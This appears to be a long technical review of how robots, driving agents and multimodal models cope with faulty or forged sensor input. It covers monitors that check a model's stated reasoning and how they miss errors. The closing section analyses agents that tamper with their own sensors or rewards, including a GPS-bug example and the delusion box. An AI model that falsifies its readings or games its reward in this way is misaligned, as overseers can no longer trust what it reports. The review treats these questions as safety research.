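Training for robustness can have a drawback that ordinary tests don't reveal. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found that a coloured spotlight could reduce SmolVLA's success in LIBERO to zero. They then trained the model on images with randomly altered colours, brightness and sharpness. The retrained model performed almost as well under the spotlight as in normal light, so the defence appeared to work.

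The researchers next removed all colour from the test pictures. On one set of tasks, the original model's success rate dropped from 89.4% to 10%, but the new version scored 90.5% in grey and 89.8% in colour. In the new version's training data, a red ball was as likely to look blue or green as red, so it reasonably learned what is in effect an observation model in which hue carries no information.

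Altering the colours hardly lowered scores on LIBERO, because its tasks seldom require a robot to distinguish objects that differ only in colour. Watanabe and colleagues asked a real arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball. In normal light, the original model succeeded 78.8% of the time and the version with altered colours 48.8%. In nine out of ten of its failures, the altered version picked up the wrong ball.

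A small change to the training solved most of the problem. The researchers stopped varying the hue but still varied the brightness, sharpness and strength of the colours. This version succeeded 95% of the time in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The same change did much less for π0.5, which reached only 51.3% in normal light. The original π0.5 had also often chosen the wrong ball, and the researchers suspect its earlier training was the cause.

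Comparing the camera image with the joint readings can't cause this kind of colour blindness, because it leaves the VLA's training unchanged. But it may not detect a misleading spotlight. Wang and colleagues found that their method could still locate the arm under changed lighting, which helps avoid false alarms. If a coloured light made a red ball look blue but the arm remained easy to recognise, the arm's position in the image would still match the joint readings, and the robot could pick up the wrong ball.

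## A driving agent told when its view is wrong

MINT helped some robot arms by telling the model which camera had failed, though part of the gain came from extra training. A driving experiment separates these two effects more cleanly. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards.

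Each car had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two vehicles that kept braking. It could accelerate and brake but not steer. Its view was a coarse overhead map showing the other vehicles, and it also received six numbers, such as its speed. It earned points for moving fast, especially early on, and 100 more for finishing. It lost 50 for a collision, for running out of time or for barely moving at the start.

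The researchers then erased vehicles from the map. An error could hide the nearest vehicle ahead, both vehicles ahead, the vehicle behind, or all of them. In a mixed test, the map switched at random between these errors and the correct version. One agent trained only on correct maps. Two others trained on mixed errors, and one of these also received a signal indicating which error was present, if any.

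Grabowsky and colleagues give most completion rates as differences between agents. The table converts them into the number of trials finished out of 60.

| View during the test | Trained on a correct view | Trained on errors, no warning | Trained on errors, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51 | 42 | 36 |
| Mixed errors | 0 | 35 | 20 |
| Nearest vehicle ahead hidden | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both vehicles ahead hidden | 0 | 6 | 1 |
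| All other vehicles hidden | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent trained on a correct view had not learned to allow for vehicles it couldn't see. When the researchers hid the nearest vehicle or both vehicles from it, it hit the one ahead every time, usually after about 44 metres.

The unwarned agent became cautious everywhere. Under mixed errors it braked 70% of the time and stayed an average of 38 metres behind the vehicle ahead. When the map showed no other vehicles, it braked 95% of the time and usually ran out of time. An empty map had probably almost always been wrong during training, so the agent had learned a little about when its view was wrong, even without a warning.

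The warned agent adjusted its caution to the type of error. In one trial, it moved closer to the vehicle ahead when the signal indicated that its view was correct or that only the vehicle behind was hidden, and it slowly dropped back when the signal indicated that a vehicle ahead was missing from its view. Under mixed errors, it braked 57% of the time, kept a gap of 29 metres and travelled about a third farther per time step than the unwarned agent.

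Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the warned agent generally does its task faster while taking account of risk. But it finished only 20 of the 60 mixed trials, against 35 for the unwarned agent. Its trials lasted 2,516 steps on average out of an allowed 7,500, so at most 20 could have run out of time, and many of its 40 failures were probably collisions. The extra speed did not make up for the failures, because its total reward was 16% lower than the unwarned agent's.

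This is odd, because extra information can't hurt an agent that uses it well. The warned agent could have ignored the signal and driven exactly like the unwarned one. The result is therefore better evidence about the training than about the value of a warning. The comparison also uses just one selected policy (the rule an agent has learned for choosing actions) for each kind of training. Chance variation between trials would rarely produce a gap of 35 to 20, but variation between training runs might.

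The agents also had no memory. They chose each action from the current view alone, so the warned agent could receive a warning that a vehicle ahead was hidden but could not recall where the vehicle had been a moment earlier. An agent with a POMDP-style belief would keep an estimate of the vehicle's position and could use the warning much better.

### Imperfect and forged warnings

The warning in this experiment came from the researchers, who had created the errors. It was always correct and specified the exact error. A real detector would miss some errors and raise false alarms.

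Suppose a car's view is wrong 10% of the time and a detector catches 90% of those errors, with no false alarms. When the detector gives no warning, the view is still wrong about 1.1% of the time. An agent trained with a perfect signal would treat the lack of a warning as proof that the view is correct. It would then drive like the agent trained on a correct view, which hit every hidden vehicle. When the detector misses an error, the unwarned agent's general caution would be safer.

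One remedy is to train the policy on the detector's real output, including its mistakes. *FT-WBC* (2026) does this for a walking robot with faulty leg joints. A network estimates the probability that each joint has failed and passes the estimates to the policy. Early in training, these estimates are little better than guesses and would disrupt learning, so the policy receives the true fault labels for the first 3,000 rounds and the estimates after that. The policy can then learn how much to rely on the estimates. The same method should work for sensor faults if the detector makes similar mistakes in use and in training.

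An attacker can break that condition. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 16 image datasets. On most of them, attacks made the model both less accurate and less uncertain. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) found that altered images can raise or lower a network's confidence, but that raising it is easier. An attack on an image may therefore also remove a warning that the network calculates from that image.

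A forged warning would make the car slow down needlessly, which is a nuisance in a side street and dangerous on a motorway. A forged all-clear is worse, since it restores full trust in a false view. Designers could let the signal make the car more cautious than a safe default, but never less. A forged all-clear would then be of little use to an attacker, but a genuine one would no longer let the car follow more closely, and closer following was the main benefit of the warning in the experiment.

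### Planners that use estimated uncertainty

Uncertainty has helped more clearly where engineers wrote the rule for using it. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, calculate the risk of hitting another vehicle at an intersection as

P(collision) = 1 − Φ(d / σ)

where d is the predicted clearance between the vehicles, σ is the typical error in that prediction, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The error combines doubt about the car's own position with doubt about where the other vehicle will be. If the risk exceeds 1%, the car restricts itself to a safe part of its lane. With a clearance of 2 metres and a typical error of 0.8 metres, the risk is 0.6% and the car goes ahead. If the error grows to 1.5 metres, the risk is 9% and it gives way.

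In simulation, this planner had no collisions. A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 36% of trials, and one that handled the probabilities inside its path search collided in 10%. Xu and colleagues also ran their system on small wheeled robots. The method depends on σ being accurate, though. A spoofed position with a small stated error would make the calculated risk too low.

Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, argue that end-to-end planners, which turn camera images into a path within one trained system, treat what they perceive as fully reliable. Their own planner divides the road into small patches and gives each one the score

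score = p (1 − H) + 0.5 H

where p is the probability that the patch is drivable and H measures doubt, from 0 when p is 0 or 1 to 1 when p is 0.5. A patch that is 90% likely to be drivable scores only 0.71. Each possible path takes the score of its worst patch, so the car tends to avoid doubtful ground without treating it as a wall. The planner did especially well on sets of difficult and safety-critical scenes.

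One such attempt helped only a little. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) had a model produce 128 possible paths from each view and used the distribution of those paths in a simple safety rule. This raised the driving score by 1.7%.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly developed uncertainty estimates and planners separately, and proposes simulating the resulting plans to find which uncertainties are worth resolving. Grabowsky's errors show why this matters, since an agent that only drives forward gains little from knowing that the vehicle behind it is hidden. But most uncertainty estimates measure confidence in a label rather than in the input, so they may not reveal a vehicle that an error has completely erased from the input.

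### When the stated reasoning changes

Some driving models write a short explanation, such as "keep distance to the lead vehicle", along with each path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether changes in these explanations can serve as a warning. They ran Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances: darkness, excessive brightness, light fog, heavy fog, and four levels of noise.

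The path deviated from the clean one by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed, 5.3 times the 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. The paper's formula combines the gaps at all 64 points of a path, so 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres at each point, and the ratio is unchanged.

The model generated equally confident statements that the lane was clear whether the picture was corrupted or clean. Only comparing the explanations for the two pictures revealed the problem, and a car on a foggy road has no clean picture to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing successive explanations or training a small classifier to predict large deviations, but they have not tested either. Comparing successive explanations would probably miss a frozen camera, since the same picture tends to produce the same explanation.

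A changed explanation, used as an alarm, caught 65% of deviations above 5 metres, and 83% of the alarms were correct. But about 44% of the disturbed pictures in the study led to such a deviation. If only 1% did, the same alarm would be correct about 6% of the time. The alarm also became less accurate as conditions got worse. Under the mildest noise, it caught 79% of large deviations and gave false alarms in 4% of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63% and gave false alarms in 27%, perhaps because the model's language component produced stock phrases that no longer reflected the picture.

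A bad image could change both the explanation and the path, so the changed explanation may not have caused the changed path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the reasoning of three models and measuring whether their paths changed to match. The newer Alpamayo 1.5 responded strongly to the meaning of the text. The effect was three to five times weaker in R1, and in a third model, ORION, the path did not depend on the text's meaning, even though the two usually agreed. The Alpamayo models were driving in an unfamiliar simulator, which may have exaggerated their response. The researchers describe a trade-off in which reasoning that controls the path is more informative to a monitor, but mistakes in it can affect braking and steering.

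In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoid needing a clean picture by checking whether Alpamayo 1.5's path matches its explanation. A separate language model compares the two, using a map of the lanes. Of 150 explanations, a third were unreliable, mostly because they relied on something the images didn't support, such as a lead vehicle that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 paths with reliable explanations, nine were unsafe. The best version of this check flagged seven of those nine, along with 18 of the 91 safe paths.

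People had sorted the reliable explanations from the rest beforehand, which nobody could do in a moving car. The check also finds only disagreement between the model's explanation and its path. If a sensor error erased the vehicle ahead, the model could accelerate and give a clear road as its explanation, and the check would find no disagreement.

### Predicting what the sensors should report

A vehicle's sudden disappearance from a car's view is another kind of evidence that the view is wrong, because vehicles don't vanish. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) proposes that a car keep a model of its surroundings and use it to predict what its perception software will report next. This extends the innovation test from positions and speeds to whole objects. A large prediction error is called a "surprise", and it may come from a sensor, the software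 that interprets the sensor's data, or a real event such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

A slower program then works out the cause. If only one sensor disagrees with the prediction, the car can ignore it for a few frames. If the sun is dazzling the cameras, the car could change lanes into a truck's shade. If many sensors disagree, the world has probably changed and the car has to update its model.

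Jha and colleagues use the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 to show what goes wrong without such a model. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software labelled the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movement, so it never established where she was heading. A model that gave more weight to its earlier estimates would have kept tracking her as one moving object, even while her label was uncertain.

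The same persistence would help in Grabowsky's test. If a vehicle 15 metres ahead disappeared in one frame, the model would register a surprise and keep the vehicle in its picture of the road for a while. It must not drop the vehicle too soon, because once it predicts an empty road, the false view matches its predictions and no longer registers as a surprise.

An error that is present from the start may cause no surprise. If perception can't detect red cars, the model contains no red cars and predicts none, so its predictions match what perception reports until the collision. Rushby (2022), in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception*, notes that another car disappearing behind the red one would still cause a surprise, and recommends adding a second perception system with a different design and different training data. Neither work includes an experiment.

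In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) built a learned version and tested it in driving simulators. The agent's network predicts a compressed description of the next situation from its memory, then forms a second description after receiving the sensor data. Surprise is a standard measure of how far the second description departs from the first, and it rose as the researchers added noise. When surprise is high, the agent looks for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the other sensors. It could drive without them because the researchers had trained it with sensors missing at random.

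Nobody told the agent which sensors had failed, but it generally kept more of its performance than the alternatives as up to five sensors failed. Compared with an agent trained on one kind of noise, it did about as well on that noise and better on glare and unstable brightness, which neither agent had trained on. This is fairly good evidence for estimating sensor health rather than training on particular disturbances. But at least one sensor always worked, and delayed images steadily reduced the agent's performance.

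Choosing the least surprising sensors also carries a risk that these tests hardly address. If only the camera detects a pedestrian stepping out, the camera is the surprising sensor, and ignoring it would be the worst response. Slowing down and checking again is safer, as it is when a lidar and a camera disagree. The controller in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) also gathers more information first, probing a sensor whenever the probability of an attack on it is neither very low nor very high.

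### Doubt in the policy or in the monitor

A policy that receives an estimate of sensor health can respond early and gradually, for instance by leaving a larger gap long before it needs to brake. It may also learn to use the estimate badly. Grabowsky's warned agent seems to have used too much of its information to drive faster. An engineer can't easily tell from inspecting a trained network how much caution a given warning will produce.

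A monitor that checks the policy's actions can use a fixed rule that engineers test separately. Jha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitor. An independent monitor has its own sensors, so it doesn't depend on the main system's view, and it intervenes at the last second, like automatic emergency braking. But it has little information about the plan, so a lane-keeping monitor might steer a car back towards a cyclist the policy was avoiding. An integrated monitor shares the main system's model of the world, so it can check the whole plan, but it also shares that model's mistakes and would approve driving into a vehicle that had been erased from the model.

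Monitors can work well when their information is adequate. In *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of robot navigation, acting on the monitor's alarm avoided the collision in 82 of 85 cases. The study also tested the monitor with delayed, noisy and missing measurements, without readjusting the alarm. Under the most severe of these conditions, one of the monitor's two warning signals covered a smaller share of the collisions that braking could prevent, and the other became more important.

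Some controllers limit the damage from a false reading without diagnosing the sensor. *CMP* (2026) describes a walking robot whose position estimate drifts when its body moves quickly. An ordinary controller reacts sharply to the false position, which shakes the body and makes the drift worse. CMP estimates whether the robot is likely to stay upright if it pursues the apparent target, and softens its response if not. In simulation with sensor noise, this raised the survival rate nearly sixfold. Like the redesigned MCAS, CMP restricts the effects of a false reading, whatever its cause.

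*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two places for doubt. It puts a safety correction after a driving policy and makes the correction stricter when the policy is uncertain. Unlike Grabowsky's agent, the policy can't trade that extra caution for speed. But the system measures uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, and all of them could treat an erased vehicle as absent. The correction would then need a signal from outside the policy, such as the surprise when a vehicle vanishes or a reading from an unaffected sensor.

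## Multimodal language models given conflicting inputs

Multimodal language models accept text together with images, video or sound, so they can compare each input with the others. These inputs can conflict. For example, a user may describe a recording wrongly, or an instruction to a robot may mention a cup that its camera doesn't show. Comparing inputs works as a safeguard only if the model detects the conflict and lets it affect the answer. Many models seem to be better at detecting conflicts than at taking them into account when they answer.

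### False details in questions about films

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 500 film clips of one to five minutes. Each clip had four multiple-choice questions: one about something visible, one about something audible, and a copy of each with a false detail in its premise. One question asks for the colour of a woman's dress when a man faces someone in a maroon polo shirt. The altered copy changes the shirt to blue. Four of the answer options are colours, and two others state that a visual or an audio detail in the question is incorrect. The correct answer to the altered copy is that the visual detail is incorrect.

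The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the models.

| Model | True premise, visual | True premise, audio | False premise, visual | False premise, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

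Seven of the eight open models accepted nearly all the false premises. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected many more, but they also rejected true premises, which is called over-rejection. Both answered only about half of the ordinary questions correctly.

Naming the colour of the dress could simply be a helpful response to a harmless slip about a shirt, so asking directly about accuracy is a clearer test. When the researchers asked the open models whether each description was accurate, Qwen2.5-Omni rejected only 5.8% of the false visual descriptions. When they asked for an explanation as well, OmniVinci rejected 86.8% of the false visual descriptions but accepted only 22.4% of the true ones. It had mostly become more likely to reject any description, so a rejection was very little evidence that a description was false.

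### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether a question's premise was false. On clips not used in training, the probes for six of the models that rarely rejected anything correctly classified 83 to 86% of the visual questions and 76 to 79% of the audio ones.

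These figures are less impressive than they look. The data contained two true premises for every false one, so always predicting "true" would be right 67% of the time. The wording also revealed some answers, and a classifier using only the question's words scored 73% for visual questions and 71% for audio. After the researchers removed from the networks' activity whatever the text could predict, the probes scored 77 to 81% for visual questions and 66 to 70% for audio. The evidence that these models detect false details is therefore good for visual questions but weak for audio.

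The researchers then used a probe to change the answers, raising the scores of the two rejection options when it indicated a false premise. Averaged over the eight open models, correct answers to questions with false premises rose from about 11% to 54%, while correct answers to ordinary questions fell from about 65% to 52%. This probe could still use the wording of the question, so some of the improvement may not depend on the visual or audio input.

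*Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that models often extract the right information from a sound or video when asked for it separately but fail to use it when answering a question. Having seven models describe their inputs in words before answering improved their results by 7.29%.

### A separate check for false premises

The same model may detect far more false premises if checking for them is its only task. In *Grounding the Ungroundable* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 68 of 150 false premises while answering questions about images. When the researchers told it not to answer and only to name anything the question assumed but the image lacked, it caught 138.

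The check did worse on a benchmark the researchers had not used during development. It caught 222 of 314 false premises and raised false alarms on 110 of 843 other questions, or 13%, compared with 4% on the development images. About two-thirds of its alarms were correct, partly because more than a quarter of the questions had false premises. If only 1% did, about 5% of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

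Ishraq and colleagues compared their full system, which uses a larger model to answer the questions, with one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Thinking. Theirs was right about 72% of the questions with false premises, against 39%, but only 57% of the others, against 69%. If all mistakes are equally bad, it is the better choice only when more than about 28% of questions have a false premise. (The systems also differ in other ways, so the check doesn't explain the whole difference.)

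### When words override a face

Inputs can also conflict when all of them are genuine, as when someone says "there's no place I would rather be" in a sarcastic voice. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, studied a fusion model that combines a speaker's words, voice and face in a small language model to predict whether the speaker's feelings are positive or negative. On four datasets, it was right in 90 to 98% of cases where the three agreed. When the words indicated the wrong answer but the voice or face indicated the right one, it was right in only 17 to 59% of cases, and its wrong answers matched the words.

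When the fusion model was run without the text, it solved 63 to 87% of the conflicts, so it could interpret the voice and face, but the text overrode them when present. This resembles the lidar that dominates a camera in sensor fusion, except that the text dominates because of how the model learned, not because it is more precise.

Comparing separate predictions exposed many of these conflicts. On one dataset, the prediction from the face alone contradicted the prediction from the words alone in 73% of conflicts and 27% of agreeing cases. On the three other datasets, the researchers also compared the network's internal state with all the inputs to its state with only the words, but that comparison detected conflicts barely better than chance. A cross-sensor consistency check may therefore work better if it compares predictions made from each input separately, before the network merges the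 inputs.

On the first of these datasets, however, acting on the disagreement by letting a confident prediction from the voice or face override the combined one raised accuracy on conflicts from 58.6% to 72.3% but lowered it on agreeing cases from 93.7% to 86.8%. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to judge each input separately. With this training, on a set of clips with misleading words, the share of correct answers that became wrong once the text was added fell only from 32.2% to 30.1%.

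General-purpose multimodal models did even worse on those clips, solving at most 32.7%, while guessing would solve half. But the researchers had kept only clips whose transcripts misled most of a panel of text-only language models, so any model that relied on the words was likely to fail. In a fairer comparison of the same clips with and without text, adding the transcript to a muted video lowered three models' accuracy by 46 to 53 percentage points.

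### Does text always win?

Multimodal models can answer from written text instead of the picture, even when asked what they see. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that used a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written across it. When asked to name the animal they saw, six of seven models answered "Dog" in all 50 trials.

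But text is not always the dominant input. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models an image, a sound and a sentence that each indicated something different, with no reason to trust one over the others. The models followed the image most often in 18 of 20 combinations of model and type of evidence. They seldom pointed out the conflict, although that would have been the best response. Gemini 3 Flash did so in at most 11.6% of cases for any type of evidence.

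The order of the inputs matters too. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told models to answer from an attached image or recording, but also gave them a false description of it. On one set of images, the model Pixtral was right 91.5% of the time with no description, 35.6% with a false description before the image, and 23.5% with a false description after it. Across six models and four datasets, putting the attachment last raised the share of answers that followed it by 10 to 28 percentage points.

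*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) concludes that a preference for text or images is mostly a product of the test rather than a fixed property of the model. That seems right given such large effects of order, and it means engineers can't measure once how much weight a model gives its camera and rely on that figure afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest asking the model again with the inputs in a different order and flagging a conflict if the answer changes. This check takes little compute, but it misses any conflict in which the model favors the same input both times.

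### How people compare

*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of about 3,400 questions that require combining video, sound, images and text or resolving a contradiction between them. In one video, a person riding a board down a sandy slope falls when the board's nose digs into the sand, but a voice claims that the front of the board snapped off. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the false claim.

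People answered 88.6% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.2% and Qwen3-Omni 44%. The human figure comes from only 250 questions, each answered by one person and chosen to cover difficulty levels more evenly than the full set does. An earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have favoured the Gemini models. The size of the gap between people and the best model is therefore uncertain.

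A third source seems to make conflicts easier to resolve. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65% of the time when a video and a soundtrack contradicted each other, and 86% of the time when there was also a still image. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the image works as a tie-breaker, just as a third sensor can show which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong. But the easiest type of question with a still image also included a spoken disclaimer, for example that a ruler in the picture was only illustrative, so the image may not explain all of the improvement.

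### Training a model to recognise its own failures

Engineers can also train a model to be less confident when its inputs conflict. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked with networks that recognise actions from video and optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture is moving. One classifier uses only the video, another only the flow, and a third combines them. Each classifier's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any answer.

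The researchers noticed that the combined prediction was often less confident than one of its parts when it was wrong. On four datasets, this happened 22 to 52 percentage points more often with wrong predictions than with correct ones. Adaptive Confidence Regularization (ACR) therefore adds a penalty during training:

penalty = ½ [max(0, c₁ − c) + max(0, c₂ − c)]

where c₁ and c₂ are the confidences of the separate predictions and c is that of the combined one. If the video classifier is 90% confident, the flow classifier 60% and the combined classifier 70%, the penalty is ½ (0.2 + 0) = 0.1.

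The network is penalised for low combined confidence, even though low combined confidence is a sign of error. It can reduce the penalty by raising its combined confidence or by lowering the confidence of the overconfident part. Liu and colleagues argue that it learns to do the latter when the inputs conflict, although the formula doesn't favour either. If someone spoofs a camera and the lidar contradicts it, combined confidence should be low, and a network that had learned to raise it would be more dangerous.

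The other half of ACR counters this by creating artificial failures. The network turns each input into a list of features, and training swaps a random number of them between the video list and the flow list. The training target for the mixed example is partly the true action and partly an extra class for abnormal inputs. If the maximum is 256 swapped features and training swaps 64, the target is 75% the true action and 25% abnormal. The network learns to be less confident when the features don't match, without needing recordings of real failures.

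The researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions and measured the share of wrong ones that also passed. On one dataset, ACR reduced this share from 52% to 42% and raised accuracy from 86.2% to 87.2%. Together, these changes cut the error rate among accepted predictions from about 8% to 6%. On the other three datasets, the share of wrong predictions that passed fell by 5 to 27 percentage points. The penalty and the feature swapping each helped alone, and using both helped most.

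These gains are useful, but the main tests provide little evidence about sensor failure. Software calculates optical flow from the video, so both inputs come from one camera and a forged video would corrupt both. In a test with blurred and otherwise damaged video, the researchers left the flow intact, but a dirty lens would affect both. They also tried ACR on a camera and a lidar, which are separate sensors, and the share of wrong predictions that passed fell only from 55.5% to 52.5%.

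Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, which shares two authors with the ACR paper. They trained 7,402 networks to compare methods meant to help multimodal models cope with new conditions. With equal tuning, the specialised methods were only slightly better than ordinary training, and all of them performed substantially worse when inputs were corrupted or missing. The comparison did not include ACR.

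### A false sentence is not a forged signal

A model with a spoofed sensor could also detect a conflict and fail to act on it, because information about a mismatch may never reach the output, whichever input is false. But the right correction may be different. In the film test, the video and sound were always genuine and only the question could be wrong. A model could score well by learning to trust its camera over the text, which would make it easier to fool with a forged video.

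Suppose that 5% of users' descriptions are wrong and 0.1% of videos are forged, independently of each other. When exactly one is false, it is the description 98% of the time. If 5% of videos are forged, the description and the video are equally likely to be the false one. The disagreement looks the same in both situations, so the model needs other evidence about which input to trust, such as a third source or a signature from the camera.

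*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) simulates a sensor failure more closely by replacing the video and leaving the question unchanged. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, declined to answer 89.2% of questions when the video was blank and 64.2% when it was swapped for a different one. The version without reasoning declined 2.5% and 20.3%, respectively. With a prompt that explicitly allowed refusal, the reasoning version declined every question about a blank video and 92.4% of those about a swapped one. Results from models that answer without reasoning may therefore underestimate what newer models can do.

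A blank or unrelated video is easy to recognise as wrong, though, because it doesn't fit the question. Someone trying to fool a security guard's AI assistant would forge a video of the usual empty corridor. If the guard asked whether the corridor was empty, there would be no mismatch between the question and the video for the model to detect.

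## Agents that can alter their own sensors

An agent may be able to falsify its own sensor readings, just as someone else can forge a video of an empty corridor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving.

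The strongest theoretical objection to giving machines a detailed model of their sensors is that an agent can use the model to plan how to alter those sensors. The observation model P(o | s, h) gives the probability of each reading o, given the state of the world s and the condition of the sensor h. A planner can also use it to find values of s or h that would produce a chosen reading. If the agent's score depends on a certain reading, the agent can obtain that reading by changing s, which may take hours of driving, or by changing h, which may take a moment.

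The objection applies only to an agent that maximises something calculated from its sensor readings and can act to alter those readings. The simulated cars that Grabowsky and colleagues trained lost points for a collision whatever their map showed, because the simulator tracked every vehicle's true position. A car that learns from rewards on a real road has no such record, so its rewards have to come from sensors or from people.

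### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe the problem in a general form. They place a device called a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. The box is a function d from observations to observations:

observation the agent receives = d(observation the world sends)

At first, d leaves observations unchanged. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for d, so it can replace any observation with any other. The box represents every shortcut of this kind, including the GPS bug.

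Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation, and it can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 every time. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the box exists, and that honest work earns an average of 0.6 if it does. Trying the box has an expected reward of at least 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Ring and Orseau assume that honest work earns the maximum reward of 1 if there is no box, so its expected reward is at most 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. The agent therefore uses the box.

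In general, the agent switches from honest work once the probability it assigns to the box exceeds 1 / (2 − r), where r is the average reward for honest work. With r = 0.6, the threshold is 71%. Even an agent that earned 0.99 honestly would switch at about 99%, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become that confident.

The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as early as possible, and its utility halves with every step of delay. It recognises the goal from its observations, so it can have the box produce those observations. If three false observations are enough and the real task takes ten steps, the box is the better choice whenever its probability of working exceeds 2³ / 2¹⁰, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to output a predictable sequence.

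The knowledge-seeking agent maximises what it learns about its environment. Suppose four descriptions of the world are still possible, and a real observation would rule out two. An observation the agent wrote itself would look the same under all four, so it would rule out none. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, which still allows occasional experiments with it. But the agent would be no use as a driver, because it has no reason to prefer the passenger's destination to anywhere else. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) describes its goal as exploring its entire world.

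Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs, and their arguments are about agents with unlimited computing power, which nobody can build. Their result concerns the best strategy for each goal, not how soon a trained network would find it. It still matters for designs that measure surprise. Zollicoffer and colleagues' driving agent ignores sensors that produce a lot of surprise, which is a sensible way to drive better. If low surprise became the agent's goal, it would have a reason to blind itself.

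### Valuing the world instead of the reading

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that designers can avoid the problem by changing what the agent values. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the state of the world that the model infers:

U = Σ P(z | history) × u(z)

Here z is a possible course of events in the world, and u(z) is its value. The sum weights each value by the probability of z given everything the agent has done and observed. In the notation for sensor health, value depends on s and not directly on o.

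One of Hibbard's examples works like a hidden switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. It can also override its view of the switch. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses the fourth, so its average score is (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it overrides its view, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves its view alone.

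The example also shows how an agent can learn that a reading and the thing it measures are separate. If the agent overrides its view for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back. Something outside the agent must have stored that value, so the simplest model that fits has one variable for the switch and another for the agent's view of it.

Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof. Both worlds contain some randomness, so the agent has to keep observing. In a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, so its goal would give it no reason to keep its sensors accurate. Traffic is random enough to avoid this problem.

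The model must also separate the true state from the sensor reading, which is harder. Suppose driving gets the car to its destination 95% of the time, and exploiting the GPS bug makes the receiver show the destination 99% of the time. The table gives the expected score for each option under three designs, assuming the car has no other evidence of its position.

| What the car maximises | Drive | Use the bug |
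|---|---|---|
| Probability that the GPS shows the destination | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Probability of being there, by a model that includes GPS failure | 0.95 | 0 |
| Probability of being there, by a model that assumes the GPS always works | 0.95 | 0.99 |

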